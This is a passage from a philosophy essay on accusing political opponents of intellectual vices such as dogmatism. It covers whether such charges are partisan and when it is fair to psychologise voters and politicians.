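The condition of agreement is easier to meet if the two sides need to agree only on what dogmatism is, not on whether Inhofe is dogmatic. He could accept that a dogmatic person refuses to look at evidence against his view, and still deny that he does so himself. The two sides could then examine how he has treated the evidence. If critics also needed the accused to admit to dogmatism, they could never accuse anyone who was really dogmatic.

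Accusing opponents of intellectual vice may feed hostility even when the accusation is fair. In Nadelhoffer and colleagues' second sample, people who saw their opponents as arrogant, irrational and closed-minded showed much more animosity towards them (0.58). The dislike may have come first, since people readily think badly of those they dislike. Researchers could test whether the accusation causes hostility by showing some people a report of a rival politician's mistake, and others a report that attributes the same mistake to his arrogance. If the second group rated his party's voters lower, the accusation would be the cause.

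### Is talk of vice partisan?

Asya Filatova complains that the theory of epistemic vice tends to be used as a political weapon. In *Vicious Minds* (Filatova, 2021), she observes that it is usually applied to people who doubt the scientific consensus, such as conspiracy theorists and religious fundamentalists. If their vices endanger democracy, as many vice theorists believe, eliminating them becomes a political task. She thinks that writers who oppose populism then use the language of vice to defend the authority of experts.

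Her complaint fits some of the best-known examples. Cassam's came largely from Brexit and the Trump and Bush administrations, and his attack on Gove relied on half a sentence of Gove's. But an uneven choice of targets doesn't make any of the charges false. Rumsfeld's treatment of his generals would look no better if Cassam had also written about a Democrat. Critics can partly answer the complaint by applying the same definition to their own side. Someone who calls a Leave voter closed-minded for ignoring economists should be able to name a finding they have considered that was inconvenient for their own view.

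### A different rule for the powerful

Accusations of intellectual vice often involve what philosophers call psychologising. *In Defense of Psychologizing* (Worsnip 2026) describes this as denying that the reasons people sincerely give really explain their beliefs, and attributing those beliefs to something else, such as upbringing or interests, to cast doubt on them. For example, a man says he opposes immigration because it lowers wages, and his friend decides that he is really afraid of foreigners.

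Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that the friend risks wronging him. She thinks people should dismiss someone's sincere reasons only when they are in a position to know that he is acting in bad faith. Hardly anyone is in that position with a stranger, let alone with millions of voters.

Shields (2026), in *Psychologizing, Authority, and Propaganda*, thinks people should psychologise by default when the speaker holds a powerful official position, and be much slower to do so with everyone else. He warns that dismissing ordinary people's reasons suggests they can't reason well enough to take a full part in politics, and can help to exclude them from it. He directs this warning particularly at researchers who study how people form beliefs.

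We have good reason to treat politicians differently. Their language changes when they go into opposition, which suggests that their stated reasons are often a poor guide to their thinking. They also have the means to answer back. Someone who wrongly decides that a minister is protecting a donor does the minister little harm, but a benefits office that dismisses a claimant's reasons can leave her without money.

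But people could easily abuse a default of suspicion by applying it only to the other party's leaders. It would also mislead them about politicians who mean what they say. On Cassam's account, Wolfowitz was thinking wishfully about Iraq, and a critic who assumed he was lying would have missed this. People who are suspicious of a politician should therefore still check what he did with the advice he received.

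A critic of a minister also does not need him to agree about what counts as a vice, because she needs to convince the voters who can remove him. But many of them voted for him, and if she suggests that only fools would have done so, they have little reason to listen to the rest of her case.
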